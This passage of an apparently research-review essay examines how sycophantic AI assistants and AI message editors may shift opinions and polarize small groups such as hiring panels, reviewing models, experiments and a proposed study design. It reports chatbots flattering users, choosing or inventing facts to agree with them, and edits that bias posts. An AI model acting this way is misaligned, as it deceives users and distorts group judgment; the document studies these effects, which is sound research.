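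Existing experiments give a rough idea of c but not of λ. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between opposite-leaning people by about a fifth, which corresponds to a c of 0.79. With that value, raising λ from 0.3 to above 0.38 would undo the benefit. For like-minded people, the largest effect in the political experiments corresponds to a c of no more than about 1.15 on a panel like this one, so 1.25 is an exaggeration. The experiments on confidence ended before any discussion, so they can't show whether an assistant raises λ, or by how much.

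### Where polarization comes from

The like-minded panel's average rose from 0.4 to 0.5 because the assistants had moved its members before the meeting, and the discussion did not raise it further. Equal averaging cannot produce group polarization by itself. Many real groups polarize without AI, so the simplest version of the model is incomplete.

Friedkin (1999), in *Choice Shift and Group Polarization*, argued that the missing part of the explanation is unequal influence. When some people sway a discussion more than others, the group's average view moves towards theirs. In a later chapter with the same title, Friedkin and Johnsen (2011) call any such movement a choice shift and treat group polarization as one kind of choice shift.

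Differences in stubbornness are enough to cause this. If members listen to each other equally but have different values of λ, and talk until their views settle, the final average is the average of their initial views weighted by λ. If the member at 0.6 has a λ of 0.8 and the other two have 0.3, the average rises from 0.40 to 0.47. If the member at 0.2 is the stubborn one instead, it falls to 0.33.

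The group's final average therefore depends on who uses an assistant. Suppose all three members have a λ of 0.3, and a conversation with an assistant raises it to 0.5 without changing the user's view. The final average is 0.44 if only the keenest member has this conversation and 0.36 if only the least keen member does. Assistants that make everyone more stubborn can also reduce polarization. In the group with a stubborn enthusiast, adding 0.2 to everyone's λ lowers the final average from 0.47 to 0.45, because the enthusiast is then less stubborn relative to the others.

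Unequal influence explains why a group's average opinion moves, but it explains frequent moves towards the extreme only if extreme members usually have more influence than moderate ones. *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) objects that this pattern of influence would make every like-minded group polarize, whatever its members' initial views. *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks* (Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues, 2017) reports that Friedkin's own experiment found little polarization.

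Gabbay and colleagues propose a different explanation that doesn't require anyone to be stubborn. People with different positions may argue for them in almost the same way. Suppose the members at 0.4 and 0.6 both argue that the candidate is excellent, while the member at 0.2 sounds doubtful. The first two will probably agree with each other first, at about 0.5, and then win over the third as a majority. To test this, they had groups of three discuss online how much to bet on American football games. Although the members of each group all leaned the same way, groups raised their bets significantly on only one side of the wager, whereas the usual theories predict a shift on both sides. If this explanation is right, assistants that give the two keener members the same arguments could help them form a majority sooner.

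Influence can also build up from one meeting to the next. Friedkin, Jia and Bullo (2016), in *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*, suggest that people become less open to influence after getting their way on an issue, and more open after failing to. The results fitted this pattern when 30 small groups discussed 15 dilemmas in a row. In their simulations, one member usually ends up with nearly all the influence, except in special cases such as a group of perfect equals. The experiment didn't involve AI, but it suggests that a member who wins an argument because an assistant made her more confident might keep some of that influence at later meetings.

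### Flattering a perfectly rational user

The Friedkin–Johnsen model doesn't explain why an assistant would change anyone's view. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model the conversation itself to explain why some people became certain of outlandish beliefs after long exchanges with a chatbot. To find out whether only careless thinkers are at risk, they assume, like Batista and Griffiths, that the user updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

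The user starts out 50% sure of a true claim. In each of 100 rounds, she says whether she thinks it is true or false, and the probability that she says "true" equals her confidence in the claim. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it. Some of the time it picks one at random and reports it honestly. The rest of the time it is sycophantic and gives whatever reply will best support what she just said, even if it has to make something up. She assumes that every reply is an honest report of a randomly chosen fact.

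With these settings, each reply multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5. She becomes 99% sure that the claim is false once she has heard 12 more replies against it than for it. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 levels of sycophancy to see how often it happened.

The model's settings imply that an honest chatbot causes a spiral in less than 1% of conversations, through an unlucky run of misleading facts. A chatbot that is always sycophantic causes a spiral in half of them, because whichever view the user expresses early on tends to prevail. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% of its replies caused significantly more spirals than an honest one. Making up facts at random did less harm than making them up to please the user, so falsehoods alone don't account for the harm.

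Chandra and colleagues then tested a sycophant that never lies but chooses which of the two facts to report. It caused fewer spirals, but still more than an honest chatbot. This is because, when the user says the claim is false, a randomly chosen fact supports her 40% of the time, while a chatbot that can choose between two facts finds a supporting one 64% of the time. If the chatbot is always sycophantic, most of the facts she hears will support the falsehood once she is more than about 71% sure of it, and she will tend to become surer.

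If a truthful chatbot is sycophantic in fewer than about 42% of its replies, there is no such point of no return, and longer conversations would tend to bring the user back to the truth. The simulation would still count her as having spiralled if she had reached 99% even once.

Warning users helps, but it doesn't protect them completely. Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows how the chatbot works and tries to infer how sycophantic it is during the conversation. She can't always tell whether it agrees with her to please her or because the evidence supports her. Spirals were significantly more common with a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of its replies than with an honest one. Above 50%, they became rarer because constant agreement made the sycophancy easier to detect. Truthful sycophants fooled informed users more often than lying ones did, probably because selective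 use of facts is harder to detect than lying.

The informed user's risk is small, however. Under Bayesian updating, she can reach 99% confidence in the falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a tiny risk matters when a billion people use chatbots, but it matters much less to one panel of five.

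The model's settings were chosen because they seemed plausible, not fitted to data on people. The paper cites an estimate that leading chatbots are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time, but that estimate measures how chatbots behave, not how users respond. A hundred rounds is also far more than most panel members would spend on one candidate.

### Users who expect to be flattered

Conlon and Schwardmann use a different model to explain why sycophantic advice brought people in their experiment closer together. Two users lean in opposite directions. An assistant has some evidence about the right answer, and tells each of them what the evidence suggests plus a slant towards that user's side. The users don't know exactly how large the slant will be, but they know its average. They subtract this average from what they hear, then combine the result with their own view. The gap between them changes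 by

w × (2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − initial gap)

where w is the weight they give to the assistant's message. This weight is larger when users are unsure of their own view, and smaller when the assistant's evidence is poor or its slant is hard to predict.

Suppose a supporter at 0.4 and a sceptic at −0.4 consult an assistant whose evidence is evenly balanced, so an unslanted message would be 0. Each gives its message a weight of 0.2.

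| Actual slant | Slant users expect | Supporter | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.32 | −0.32 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.36 | −0.36 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.44 | −0.44 | 0.88 |

In the second row, the supporter hears 0.2, subtracts the slant and moves towards 0. The sceptic does the same from the other side, and the gap shrinks by a fifth, as it did with the ordinary chatbot. In the fourth row, the assistant is much more sycophantic than the users expect, and their views no longer converge, as happened with the more sycophantic chatbot. If users came to expect a slant of 0.6, however, the gap would shrink to 0.64 again, so in this model sycophancy does no lasting harm as long as people know how much of it to expect.

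The numbers in the table are invented, and they resemble the experiment's results only because it was easy to choose numbers that would. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't estimate the slant, the expected slant or the weight from their data. One piece of evidence they cite in support is that people who used AI less than weekly converged less. In their account, these people, like the users in the third row, underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are.

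But the formula implies that such people should also have converged less with the more sycophantic chatbot, and by the same amount. Instead, the gap narrowed with that chatbot by about 0.03 standard deviations among both frequent and infrequent users. The results fit better with the idea that infrequent users gave the chatbot's messages less weight. They also rated it as less useful, by 0.43 standard deviations. These comparisons are uncertain, but they leave little reason to think that inexperienced users are especially naive.

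The two models differ mainly in what users know about the assistant's slant. Conlon and Schwardmann's users know the average slant from the start, whereas Chandra and colleagues' users either don't suspect any or have to work it out from the conversation. Another difference is that every message in Conlon and Schwardmann's model contains the assistant's evidence, which a user who knows the slant can recover. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a sycophantic reply replaces an honest one, so a user who recognises the sycophancy can ignore the reply but can't find out what the honest one would have been.

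The length of the conversation also matters. Conlon and Schwardmann's assistant sends only one message, so a user's new opinion can't influence the next reply. They also calculate the average effect, while Chandra and colleagues count rare extremes. Most people could therefore become more moderate after talking to an assistant while a few become certain of something false. A three-minute conversation about a tax bill is closer to Conlon and Schwardmann's model, and weeks of conversation about a personal theory are closer to Chandra and colleagues' model. A panel member's evening with an assistant is probably closer to Conlon and Schwardmann's, unless she keeps going back to ask about the same candidate.

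### Chatbots and conformity in a large network

*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) models sycophancy and social influence together. Each person's belief is a number, positive if they are deluded and negative if they see reality correctly. A chatbot's reinforcement pushes this number up or down, the person's contacts pull it towards their own beliefs, and chance events disturb it. A few well-connected "teachers" start out wrong too, but they move steadily towards the truth and ignore everyone else's beliefs.

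Ghosh and colleagues derive a formula for the tipping point, when the teachers pull the rest of the network out of its delusion, and it closely matches their simulations of most kinds of large network. They also find that a few very well-connected teachers who learn fast do better than many who learn slowly, provided that the teachers start out more deluded than the network is at the tipping point. This result depends on their assumption that doubling the teachers' learning speed costs as much as doubling their share of the network's connections, which may be far from true.

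The formula applies only if people can settle into either of two stable beliefs. The settings listed for the paper's main illustration don't meet this condition, because without teachers they give people only one stable belief, the delusion. The illustration therefore assumes that chatbots lead everyone astray in the same direction, whereas a sycophantic chatbot agrees with believers and sceptics alike.

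None of the model's settings come from data on people. The formula is also more accurate for larger networks, so it is of little use for a panel of five.

### AI that edits what people say to each other

A panel member might also ask an assistant to polish her comments before she sends them to her colleagues. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested how such editing affects the opinions readers see in a text. They asked nine models to write or improve social media posts on 13 disputed topics, based on texts by real people, and told the models to preserve the original meaning. The edits still shifted the opinions the posts expressed. For example, Gemma 3 made posts more favourable to every topic except atheism.

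To work out the consequences, Tsirtsis and colleagues add an editing step to the Friedkin–Johnsen model. People hear their contacts' edited views instead of their real ones, and each edit pulls a view part of the way towards a position that the AI treats as neutral. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced, the group's average eventually moves by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ) × pull)

times as much as a single round of editing would have moved it.

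Suppose the like-minded panel, with an average of 0.4 and a λ of 0.3, uses an assistant that pulls every message a tenth of the way towards "certainly hire". One round of editing raises the average message to 0.46. But members respond to the edited messages and write new ones, which the assistant edits again, and the average of their actual opinions settles at 0.51. If the members were more stubborn, with a λ of 0.5, it would settle at 0.45. Stubbornness can prolong disagreement in a mixed group, but here it limits the effect of the assistant's bias.

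This kind of editing is a bias rather than sycophancy, because it pulls everyone in the same direction. A sycophantic assistant would exaggerate each writer's existing view. Tsirtsis and colleagues don't analyse that case, but their basic equation covers it. If the assistant makes every message 10% stronger and λ is 0.3, the like-minded panel's average rises from 0.40 to 0.52. Strengthening the members' views by 10% once, before the meeting, would raise it only to 0.44. In an evenly split panel, the two sides' exaggerations cancel out and nobody's final view changes. These results assume that people keep exchanging messages until their views settle. After two rounds, the like-minded panel's average would reach only 0.45.

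Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom let Gemma 3 edit their posts about abortion. The average opinion shifted up to 8.9 times as much as it would have from a single round of editing. They estimated the effect of editing from real AI output, but assumed users' stubbornness and initial opinions. In the simple formula, a factor of 8.9 requires a λ of about 0.1 or less, which means that people give what they hear at least nine times as much weight as their own initial view, and members of few hiring panels are likely to do that.

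An AI tool can favour one side and still support both sides more often than it opposes them. Tsirtsis and colleagues had the chatbot Grok comment on 78 posts about abortion, using X's published instructions for its "Explain this post" feature. Grok's comments supported pro-choice posts 35% of the time and opposed them 10% of the time. They supported pro-life posts more than half the time and opposed them 4% of the time. The difference between the two sides came mainly from an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives", and was no longer statistically significant without it.

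### AI that summarises what the group thinks

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that collects everyone's opinions and gives them all the same summary, as a shared assistant might. The AI isn't sycophantic, because it doesn't adapt the summary to the reader, but it can still mislead a group by giving some members' views too much weight.

In these models, everyone starts with one equally reliable piece of information, so the group's best judgment is the plain average of its initial views. People then repeatedly average their views with those of others and with the AI's summary. Nobody is stubborn, so the group always ends up with a single shared view. The further this view is from the plain average, the worse the group's judgment.

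Groups can give the majority too much weight even without AI. If everyone on a panel of three supporters and two sceptics gives people on their own side three times as much weight as people on the other, the supporters' initial views end up with 65% of the influence, although supporters make up only 60% of the panel. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that an AI makes matters worse if it gives the majority too much weight in its summary. For a panel split three to two, any weight above 69% is certain to do harm if all members rely on the AI equally. An assistant that mostly summarised what the more talkative supporters said could easily exceed this threshold.

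Giving the minority extra weight doesn't reliably solve the problem. When members rely only a little on the AI, the extra weight helps if the two sides listen to each other moderately. If they already listen to each other well, it overcorrects, and if they hardly listen, it also makes the group's judgment worse.

Updating the summary too quickly is another problem, because the summary then mostly reflects opinions that the AI's earlier summaries have already influenced, and members mistake the AI's influence for new information. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when people differ greatly in how much they favour their own side, an AI that updates too fast has practically no way of weighting their views that reliably improves on having no AI. Such a weighting does exist if the AI updates slowly enough.

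They find that separate summaries of different topics work better, as long as each draws on the people who know most about its topic and those people rely on it more than others do. A hiring panel could ask for one summary of the candidate's technical skills from the members who tested them, and another of her record from those who spoke to her former colleagues. The results are theoretical, and none of the model's settings were fitted to data from people. Because everyone in the model eventually agrees, the model can't be used to test whether a summary would help a panel whose members remain divided.

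## Experiments on AI use and live group deliberation

Models can't show how people talk to one another after consulting an AI assistant, and only a few experiments have tested this. In the most relevant one, spending seven minutes alone with a chatbot improved the discussion that followed. However, that chatbot had instructions not to take anyone's side, and no experiment seems to have tested a sycophantic one in the same way.

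### Seven minutes with a neutral chatbot

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for the public broadcasters NPR and PBS, requiring people to work, volunteer or study to keep Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting local police use live facial recognition in public.

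Everyone first read a short factual briefing and rated their agreement with the policy from 1 to 7. They then spent seven minutes on their own. In 128 groups, each member talked about the policy with a chatbot. In 132, each member wrote answers to the questions the chatbot was meant to explore, and in 131, each member watched an unrelated video. After a second survey, the groups discussed the policy by text for ten minutes without AI, then completed a third survey.

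The chatbot, which ran on Google's open model Gemma 4, was meant to help people explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and think about how an opponent might reason. Li and colleagues instructed it not to "praise, validate, or criticize the user's stance", and to avoid even small remarks like "that makes sense". So the experiment can show that the effects of private AI use carry over into a discussion, but it can't show whether the effects of sycophancy do.

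Li and colleagues measured the quality of the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index. It gives a message points when the writer justifies claims, responds to counterarguments or looks for common ground, among other things. The table shows the differences in standard deviations.

| Groups | Chatbot against video | Chatbot against writing | Writing against video |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 391 | +0.31 | +0.27 | +0.05 |
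| 303 with members on both sides | +0.38 | +0.30 | +0.08 |
| 88 without opposing members | +0.04 | +0.07 | −0.04 |

A difference of 0.31 means that about 62% of the chatbot groups scored higher than the median video group. Writing had almost no effect on the discussion, even though it covered the same questions, so getting a response seems to have mattered.

One participant's conversation shows how this might work. The participant strongly opposed facial recognition because people can't consent to it, and the chatbot asked how a supporter concerned about public safety would see the privacy problem. In the group discussion, they opposed the policy as strongly as before but mentioned that the technology could help catch criminals and find missing people. Another participant with the same opening view, who had only written about it, mostly told the group stories about police misuse.

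Gemma also did the scoring, and it might have given higher scores to phrases that people had picked up from it. Its scores for whole groups correlated at 0.88 with those of another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its scores for 89 single messages correlated at 0.70 with those of human raters. This agreement is reasonable, but a high score doesn't mean that a group reached a good conclusion, because the groups had no decision to make and the policies had no correct answer.

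The chatbot's estimated effect was 0.38 in groups with opposing members and 0.04 in groups without them. This may mean that the chatbot helps only when people disagree, but the difference could also be chance. There were only about 29 groups per condition without opposing members, too few to reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.74. The topic might also explain part of the difference, because about three quarters of the groups without opposing members were discussing public broadcasting.

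### When opinions moved

The chatbot didn't significantly increase people's certainty. On a seven-point scale, their certainty was 0.12 points higher after using the chatbot than after the video, and 0.01 points higher than after writing. There was still no significant difference after the discussion. The chatbot also didn't make people's positions significantly more extreme. Writing made them more extreme by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 3, which was barely significant. This fits the older finding that people become more extreme by stating their own views, but the effect had disappeared by the end of the discussion.

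The chatbot mainly affected when people changed their ratings of the policy. Before the discussion, 30.1% of chatbot users changed their rating, compared with 23.0% of the writers and 17.4% of those who watched the video. The average change, in either direction, was 0.42 points for chatbot users and 0.24 for the video group. During the discussion, chatbot users changed less than the video group (0.55 points versus 0.70). From start to finish, people in all three conditions moved by nearly the same amount (0.73 to 0.79 points) and in the same direction, so some chatbot users seem to have done their rethinking before the discussion.

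This matters for measuring group polarization, which Li and colleagues found in the groups without opposing members. Discussion made opinions in those groups more extreme in every condition, but it had no significant effect on extremity in groups with members on both sides. The table shows the increases in the groups without opposing members, on the scale from 0 to 3. The "before discussion" column is the total minus the increase during discussion.

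| Preparation | Before discussion | During discussion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Writing | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Video | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The chatbot appears to have reduced polarization by about a tenth when opinions are measured from before the chat to the end of the meeting, and by a third when they are measured only from the beginning of the meeting. Even the larger difference could easily be chance, so there is no good evidence that the chatbot protected like-minded groups from polarization.

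Discussion also brought the most distant members of each group closer together, by 0.56 points after the chatbot, 0.45 after writing and 0.37 after the video. Li and colleagues think the chatbot may have prepared people to find more common ground. That is plausible, but the difference between 0.56 and 0.37 is again small enough to be due to chance.

Everyone in a group had the same preparation, which is unlikely on a real hiring panel. This experiment can't show whether a single member who had talked to the chatbot would have improved the whole discussion or had no effect on it.

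### The Habermas Machine

Two years earlier, researchers at Google DeepMind had tested an AI that replaced the discussion. They named it the Habermas Machine after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five.

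Each person privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the most popular drafts. Members ranked these drafts, wrote criticisms of the winner, and received a revised version.

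The Habermas Machine picked text that its users were likely to approve of, a method that might seem to encourage sycophancy. But all of them received the same text, so it couldn't be tailored to agree with each person.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement within each group by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group split four to one scores 60 points, and a unanimous group scores 100. Scores rose by about 8 points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

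Reading other people's opinions wasn't enough to cause the convergence. In another 75 groups, members rated each other's paragraphs instead of a group statement, and their scores didn't change. The AI may not have been essential, though. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and in an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly in rounds that the human mediator won. The human mediators were ordinary participants who had some training and could earn a bonus, so professionals might have done better.

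Opinions also drifted towards the side that already had more support. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26%. This looks like a mild form of group polarization, even though the members ended up closer together. The statements don't seem to have neglected the minority. They gave minority opinions a weight of 29% at first, which matched the minority's share of the group, and 36% after the criticisms.

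Tessler and colleagues then repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, and agreement rose again. Support for reducing the number of people in prison went from 60% to 75%, for example, but opinions on Brexit didn't change. As in the old experiments with opposing camps, people seem to have changed their minds less on a question they had argued about for years.

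This is encouraging evidence about a shared assistant carefully built for the purpose, but we can infer little from it about ChatGPT in a group chat. In a later review of the field, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) noted that there was still fairly little empirical work on how well such tools perform. Most of the newer experiments with AI facilitators measured the quality of decisions or the range of arguments, not whether members ended up less divided.

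### Experiments that come close

A search in December 2026 found no experiment that gave every member of a group a sycophantic private assistant and then had the group deliberate. Two experiments include parts of this design.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) had 711 Americans discuss a political topic in groups of three or four. The discussions ran for four three-minute rounds, and people could move to another group after each one. In some sessions, GPT-4o privately suggested messages for each person to send. One version had instructions to "reinforce the participant's stance (even if it is divisive)". A second version also took the other members' views into account and looked for common ground.

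With the reinforcing version, 45% of all messages began as AI suggestions, and people sent nearly all of these unedited. They also sent up to 38% more messages than people without AI.

The effect on division is unclear. The average opinions of different groups moved apart by about 0.11 points per round on a seven-point scale without AI, and by about 0.29 with the reinforcing version. But the reinforcing version did not significantly change the main measure, which was how strongly people clustered with others who shared their opinion. The version that looked for common ground reduced this clustering, while simply instructing people to look for common ground did not.

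Only 6.4% of participants changed their opinion, so the groups moved apart mostly because people switched between them. Members of a hiring panel can't switch to another panel. The AI also helped people write during the discussion but didn't advise them beforehand, so nobody arrived with a view that an assistant had already confirmed.

The second experiment had the right order, with AI use before human discussion, but it had no group. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people discussed whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. They talked first to a chatbot that always agreed with them, always disagreed or gave both sides, and then to a member of the research team, who followed a script, disagreeing at first and gradually moving towards a compromise.

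| Chatbot | People who changed their stance after the chat | Share of later exchanges in which they agreed with the other person |
|---|---|---|
| Always agreed | 33% | 49% |
| Gave both sides | 31% | 39% |
| Always disagreed | 59% | 31% |

Participants with the agreeable chatbot agreed with the other person most often, the opposite of what we would expect if affirmation makes people stubborn. Song and colleagues suggest that these participants had picked up the chatbot's manner. That would be a surprising benefit of sycophancy, though people who agree out loud can also leave their doubts unspoken.

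This is weak evidence. Results for the agreeable chatbot differed significantly only from those for the disagreeable one, so the agreeable chatbot's users may have behaved normally while the disagreeable one's users had grown tired of agreeing. The analysis also treated 502 exchanges as independent, though they came from 83 people. A third of the people whose chatbot agreed with everything still changed their stance, which suggests that the measure was noisy. Finally, each conversation continued until both sides agreed, so the experiment couldn't show whether sycophancy makes agreement harder to reach.

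*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports a third experiment, which placed 127 people in groups with varying proportions of AI agents. However, the groups' task was to agree on shared descriptions, and the agents were members rather than advisers.

### The missing experiment

The experiment that would settle the matter needs four conditions before the group discussion. Some participants would spend the time on an unrelated task without an assistant. The others would talk to a neutral assistant, an ordinary one or a strongly sycophantic one. Ibrahim and colleagues have written instructions for a neutral chatbot that gives several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and they matched its tone and format to those of their sycophantic chatbot. Researchers could use Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline chatbot as the ordinary assistant and their more sycophantic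 chatbot as the strongly sycophantic one.

Comparing the sycophantic assistant with the neutral one would isolate the effect of affirmation. Determining whether people should consult ChatGPT before a meeting would require a separate comparison between the ordinary assistant and no assistant.

Half the groups would be like-minded and half mixed, which makes eight combinations. The researcher should randomly assign people to the two kinds of group and use the same topics for both. Otherwise the effect of the kind of group can't be separated from the effect of the topic, as happened with public broadcasting. This design only works if opinion is fairly evenly divided. Huq and colleagues solved that problem by surveying people on seven topics and choosing the most evenly split topic for each session.

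Groups of four would be better than groups of three because a mixed group of three always leaves one person outnumbered. With two people on each side, any change in the gap between the two sides is easier to interpret.

Everyone would give their position privately before the advice, after it and after the discussion. Li and colleagues asked only for positions in the first survey because they worried that more questions would prompt people to reflect. Questions about confidence and what other members think could also wait until the second survey, since random assignment should make the conditions similar at the start. The main result for like-minded groups would be how far the average position had moved in the direction it already leaned, and for mixed groups, the gap between the two sides.

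### How many groups it would take

The researcher should count groups, not people, when analysing what happens after the discussion. If one persuasive member wins over the other three, three answers change, but only one thing has happened. The usual correction divides the number of people by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the size of the group and *ρ* is the correlation between its members' answers. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.5, 400 people provide only as much information as 160 independent ones. Before the discussion, members haven't influenced each other yet, so the researcher can analyse the effect of the advice person by person.

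To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

groups. For a *d* of 0.30, about the size of the improvement that Li and colleagues found in discussion quality, this is 174 groups. Eight arms would need 1,392 groups, or 5,568 people. About a fifth of Li and colleagues' recruits didn't make it into the final sample, so the researcher would have to recruit nearly 7,000. At the same pay of $20 an hour for half an hour, the 5,568 who finished would cost about $56,000, which is well within reach of a large laboratory.

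Adjusting for covariates, meaning other facts about the groups that help predict the result, reduces the number of groups needed. If members' initial opinions explained half the variation in their final ones, 87 groups per arm would be enough. Li and colleagues had about 130 per arm, which gives a 68% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.30 without covariates and an 80% chance if covariates explain a quarter of the variation.

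However, the effect on opinions may well be smaller than 0.30. In the decision tasks, extra sycophancy widened the gap between opposite-leaning people by 0.18 standard deviations, so each side moved by only about 0.09. Averages of four people vary roughly half as much as individual answers, so if discussion neither amplifies nor shrinks the shift, the difference between like-minded groups would be about 0.2 standard deviations of the group averages. Detecting that would take about 390 groups per arm without adjusting for covariates. Showing that the effect of sycophancy differs by 0.30 between like-minded and mixed groups would take about 350 per arm. A null result with 50 groups per arm would therefore be very weak evidence that sycophancy has no effect.

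### What the results would mean

One rival account, *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025), treats affirmation as useful preparation. It starts from the theory that people are good at finding arguments for their own side and spotting flaws in other people's. If so, a group can divide the work, with each member making the best case for one view and the others criticizing it.

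They propose that people first form their own ideas, then let an AI strengthen these with light affirmation, and finally have it raise objections before the meeting. They haven't tested this, and they expect it to work only if members disagree and examine each other's arguments. A purely sycophantic assistant would also fail to raise the objections.

| Account | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
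| Sycophancy makes groups more extreme. | With sycophantic assistants, like-minded groups end up further out than with neutral ones, and the two sides of mixed groups end up further apart. |
| Ordinary advice moderates people. | With ordinary assistants, the two sides of mixed groups are closer than without AI, both before and after the discussion. |
| Discussion cancels out the advice. | Groups differ after the advice but not after the discussion. |
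| Affirmation makes people stubborn. | Positions are similar after the advice, but people with sycophantic assistants are surer and move less during the discussion. |
| Affirmation sharpens arguments. | Mixed groups with sycophantic assistants reach better conclusions than those with neutral ones, while like-minded groups don't. |

More than one of these could be true. For example, ordinary advice might moderate people while strong sycophancy makes them stubborn.

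Testing the last account requires a task with a correct answer, or at least an expert one, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the arguments were better or just more forceful. Political topics don't have such answers, so researchers might have to run the experiment twice, once with a policy question and once with a task like choosing between job candidates, as in the hidden-profile experiments.

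If there were enough groups and like-minded ones became more extreme by the same amount in all four arms, that would count against the first account. If the sycophantic and neutral assistants had the same effect, and both differed from having no assistant, the cause would be something common to using either one, such as putting one's view into words. Adding Li and colleagues' writing exercise as a fifth arm would help check this.
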